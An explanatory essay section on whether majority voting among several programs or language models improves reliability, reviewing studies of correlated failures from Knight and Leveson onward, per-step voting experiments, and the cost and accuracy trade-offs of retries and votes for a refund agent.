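Long before language models, engineers hoped that voting would make ordinary software more reliable. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program from one specification, and the programs vote on each result. According to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), the method was first proposed in 1978, but N versions cost about N times as much as one, so interest came mostly from builders of safety-critical systems. Language models have made extra versions cheap, and people have started experimenting with the method again.

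The method relies on independently written programs failing independently. Knight and Leveson tested this with 27 versions of one program in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986). Ganssle, the editor of *The Embedded Muse*, writes that each version went through a million automated tests and that many failed in exactly the same way on the same inputs. For the problem they used, Knight and Leveson rejected the assumption that the versions failed independently at the 99% confidence level.

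In a follow-up paper, *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment*, Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) report that the versions were individually extremely reliable but failed together much more often than expected. They also concluded that minor differences in how the teams worked would do little to prevent this. The teams didn't need to copy each other's mistakes to fail together, since some inputs may be harder for everyone to handle.

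Knight and Leveson stress in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that they examined only one aspect of N-version programming, the independence of failures. The experiment therefore doesn't show that the method is useless. Three versions that sometimes fail together can still be better than one, but their separate failure rates aren't enough to calculate how much better.

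### Several models

A team that wants more varied votes can use models from different companies. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how varied such models are.

| Source of the answers | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer when both models were wrong | Expected from random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face leaderboard | 349 | 12,032 | 42.3% | 12.7% |
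| Stanford's Helm leaderboard | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33.3% |

Models from the same company or with the same basic design agreed more. More accurate models also agreed more on their errors, even when they came from different companies, so better models may add less variety to a vote. Kim and colleagues also found correlated errors in a third experiment, in which 20 models rated 1,800 pairs of CVs and job descriptions.

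The percentages in the table measure how often two models give the same wrong answer when both fail, but not how often both fail on the same question. That rate also matters, because if a second model is nearly always right when the first is wrong, their answers in the few cases where both fail make little difference.

Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, tested an actual vote. They gave 15 models 305 multiple-choice questions on Colombian law at temperature zero. The majority was right on 84.3%, while the best single model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was right on 90.5%. On questions that models got wrong, the failing models chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. (If this is the share that chose the most common wrong option, it overstates the agreement, because a question that only one model missed counts as 100%.)

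The majority vote beat 11 of the 15 models and scored almost ten points above their average of 74.6%, so Manrique and colleagues go too far in concluding that voting "does not help". A team that didn't know which model was best would have been better off with the vote than with a model chosen at random, though a few hundred marked questions are enough to find a good model and use only that one. The models' errors were clearly not independent, since a vote among 15 independent models with the same average accuracy would have scored about 98%.

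They also point out that at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, and take this to mean that the models collectively know the answer. But each question had four options. If 15 people guessed at random, at least one would be right on

1 − 0.75^15 = 98.7%

of the questions. The 98.4% is therefore poor evidence of hidden knowledge that a cleverer vote could recover.

Even when models fail independently, a vote can do worse than its best member. If one model is right 95% of the time and two others 70%, the majority is right only 88.9% of the time, because the two weaker models sometimes outvote the better one. In tests by Fortuna and Bertalanič, the best team of five different models reached 83.2%, far above its members' average of 61.0% but below the 86.8% that its strongest member reached alone. On numerical estimates, however, five small models from different developers together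 had a smaller error than the best of them alone, because their biases partly cancelled.

*Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu, 2026) takes account of both accuracy and overlap when selecting models. Its method starts with the most accurate model and keeps adding the one that provides the most new information about the right answer. The paper proves that if errors were independent, the most accurate models would always be the best choice.

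On true-or-false medical questions, five models chosen this way had an error rate of 16.3%, compared with 17.0% for the five most accurate models. The chosen team included models from OpenAI, Google and two Chinese developers, while four of the five most accurate came from OpenAI. A method that penalised overlap more heavily had a higher error rate, about 17.3%, because it picked weak models just for being different. On general-knowledge questions, six chosen models had an error rate of 14.1%, compared with 14.9% for the six most accurate.

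These gains are real but small. In one run of the medical test, the best model alone was right 83.1% of the time, and four extra calls raised that by roughly half a percentage point. The method also needs thousands of questions with known answers, because it learns what each combination of votes implies instead of taking a simple majority.

Turkmen and colleagues also calculate how far voting could go if all the models were equally accurate and equally correlated. With infinitely many models, each with accuracy α, the error rate would still be

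Φ( Φ⁻¹(1 − α) / √ρ )

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and ρ is the correlation between the models' underlying tendencies to fail. If α is 0.8 and ρ is 0.55, the average they measured on the medical questions, the error rate never falls below about 13%.

### Votes at every step

In theory, voting helps most in long chains. In the earlier example, an agent with 100 independent steps at 99% each completed about 37% of its tasks. If the system runs the whole task three times, at least two runs are right 30% of the time. If it instead takes three votes on each step, the error rate per step falls from 1% to about 0.03%, and the whole task succeeds 97% of the time. Both methods use 300 calls, but voting on each step stops an error before later steps build on it.

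Systematic errors also reduce this gain. Suppose the model always fails on 0.5% of steps and fails at random 0.5% of the time on the others. A single run still succeeds about 37% of the time, but three votes per step raise that only to about 60%.

The MAKER experiment of 2025 showed that votes at every step can work on a very long task. A language model solved the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving discs between pegs, in more than a million moves without an error. For each move, the system kept sampling until one answer led by a fixed number of votes, k. If runs are independent and there is one competing wrong answer, the wrong one wins with probability

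1 / (1 + (p / (1 − p))^k)

When p is 0.99 and the required lead is three votes, the chance of error at each step is about one in a million, so a task of a million steps would succeed about 36% of the time. A lead of four raises the success rate to 99% and takes about one more vote per step.

MAKER's million moves were measured, but the task was unusually suitable. A short rule gives the correct next move from the current position, so each step is small, has one right answer and looks much like the others. A program can compare the votes exactly. The calculation also assumes that the right answer is the most likely one at every step. If p is 0.4 at one of the million steps, a vote with a required lead of three gets that step right only 23% of the time. A refund decision, by contrast, can depend on an ambiguous policy, and splitting the decision into smaller questions doesn't settle what the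 policy means.

Patel and colleagues, who work for Lyzr, which sells AI agents, make much broader claims for business tasks. Their Six Sigma Agent splits invoice checks, support tickets and contract analysis into small actions and has models from different companies vote on each one. They report that five votes reduce a 5% error rate to 0.11%, and that increasing the number to 13 when votes are contested reduces it to 3.4 errors per million actions.

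These figures were calculated rather than measured and, according to an appendix, "follow directly from the binomial probability formula", which assumes that the votes are independent. The main result of 3.4 errors per million for 13 votes is wrong, because the formula gives about 1.0. The 3.4 is the industrial target that gave the system its name. The published procedure also accepts an answer once 60% of the votes agree, so a wrong majority of three to two would never trigger extra votes.

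Patel and colleagues give a separate upper limit on the error rate when errors are correlated. At the correlation of 0.08 that they report for models from different companies, the limit is about 4,000 errors per million. That would still be a good result, but it is more than a thousand times their headline figure.

Confirming a rate of 3.4 errors per million would take almost 900,000 actions in a row without a mistake, and Patel and colleagues don't say how many they checked. Butler and Finelli raised this problem at NASA long before language models, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*. They argued that experiments can't justify the assumption of independence at extremely low failure rates, and that the other arguments for it are too weak to replace experimental evidence.

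### What the extra calls buy

The table compares several methods for the refund model. The retry method uses the invented filter from the guardrail example, which catches 80% of wrong answers and flags 3% of right ones. When the filter flags an answer, the model tries again, and the system accepts the second answer whatever it is.

| Method | Average calls | Success if runs are independent | Success if the same fifth always fails | Extra delay |
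|---|---|---|---|---|
| One run | 1 | 0.80 | 0.80 | None |
| One retry if the filter objects | 1.18 | 0.923 | 0.80 | A second call on 18% of requests |
| Two runs, and a third if they disagree | 2.32 | 0.896 | 0.80 | A further call on 32% of requests |
| Three votes at once | 3 | 0.896 | 0.80 | Waiting for the slowest of three |
| Five votes at once | 5 | 0.942 | 0.80 | Waiting for the slowest of five |

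Retrying is the most efficient option if the shop has a good check, because it makes extra calls only when an answer looks suspicious. Without a check, running the model twice, and a third time only if the first two answers disagree, gives the same decisions as three votes with fewer calls. In either case, the system has to finish retrying or voting before it calls the payment tool, because three runs of an agent that can pay might send three refunds.

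When votes run in parallel, delay grows more slowly than the number of votes. Patel and colleagues put the increase for five parallel calls at 47%, because the system has to wait for the slowest one. They also claim to cut costs by 80%, but that saving comes from cheaper models, not from voting.

The results in the fourth column are a reason to measure before paying for any of these methods. The shop could run a few hundred marked requests five times each and see whether the same ones fail every time. If they do, a different model is probably a better purchase than more votes. On the Colombian law questions, one call to any of the four best models gave better results than fifteen calls and a vote.
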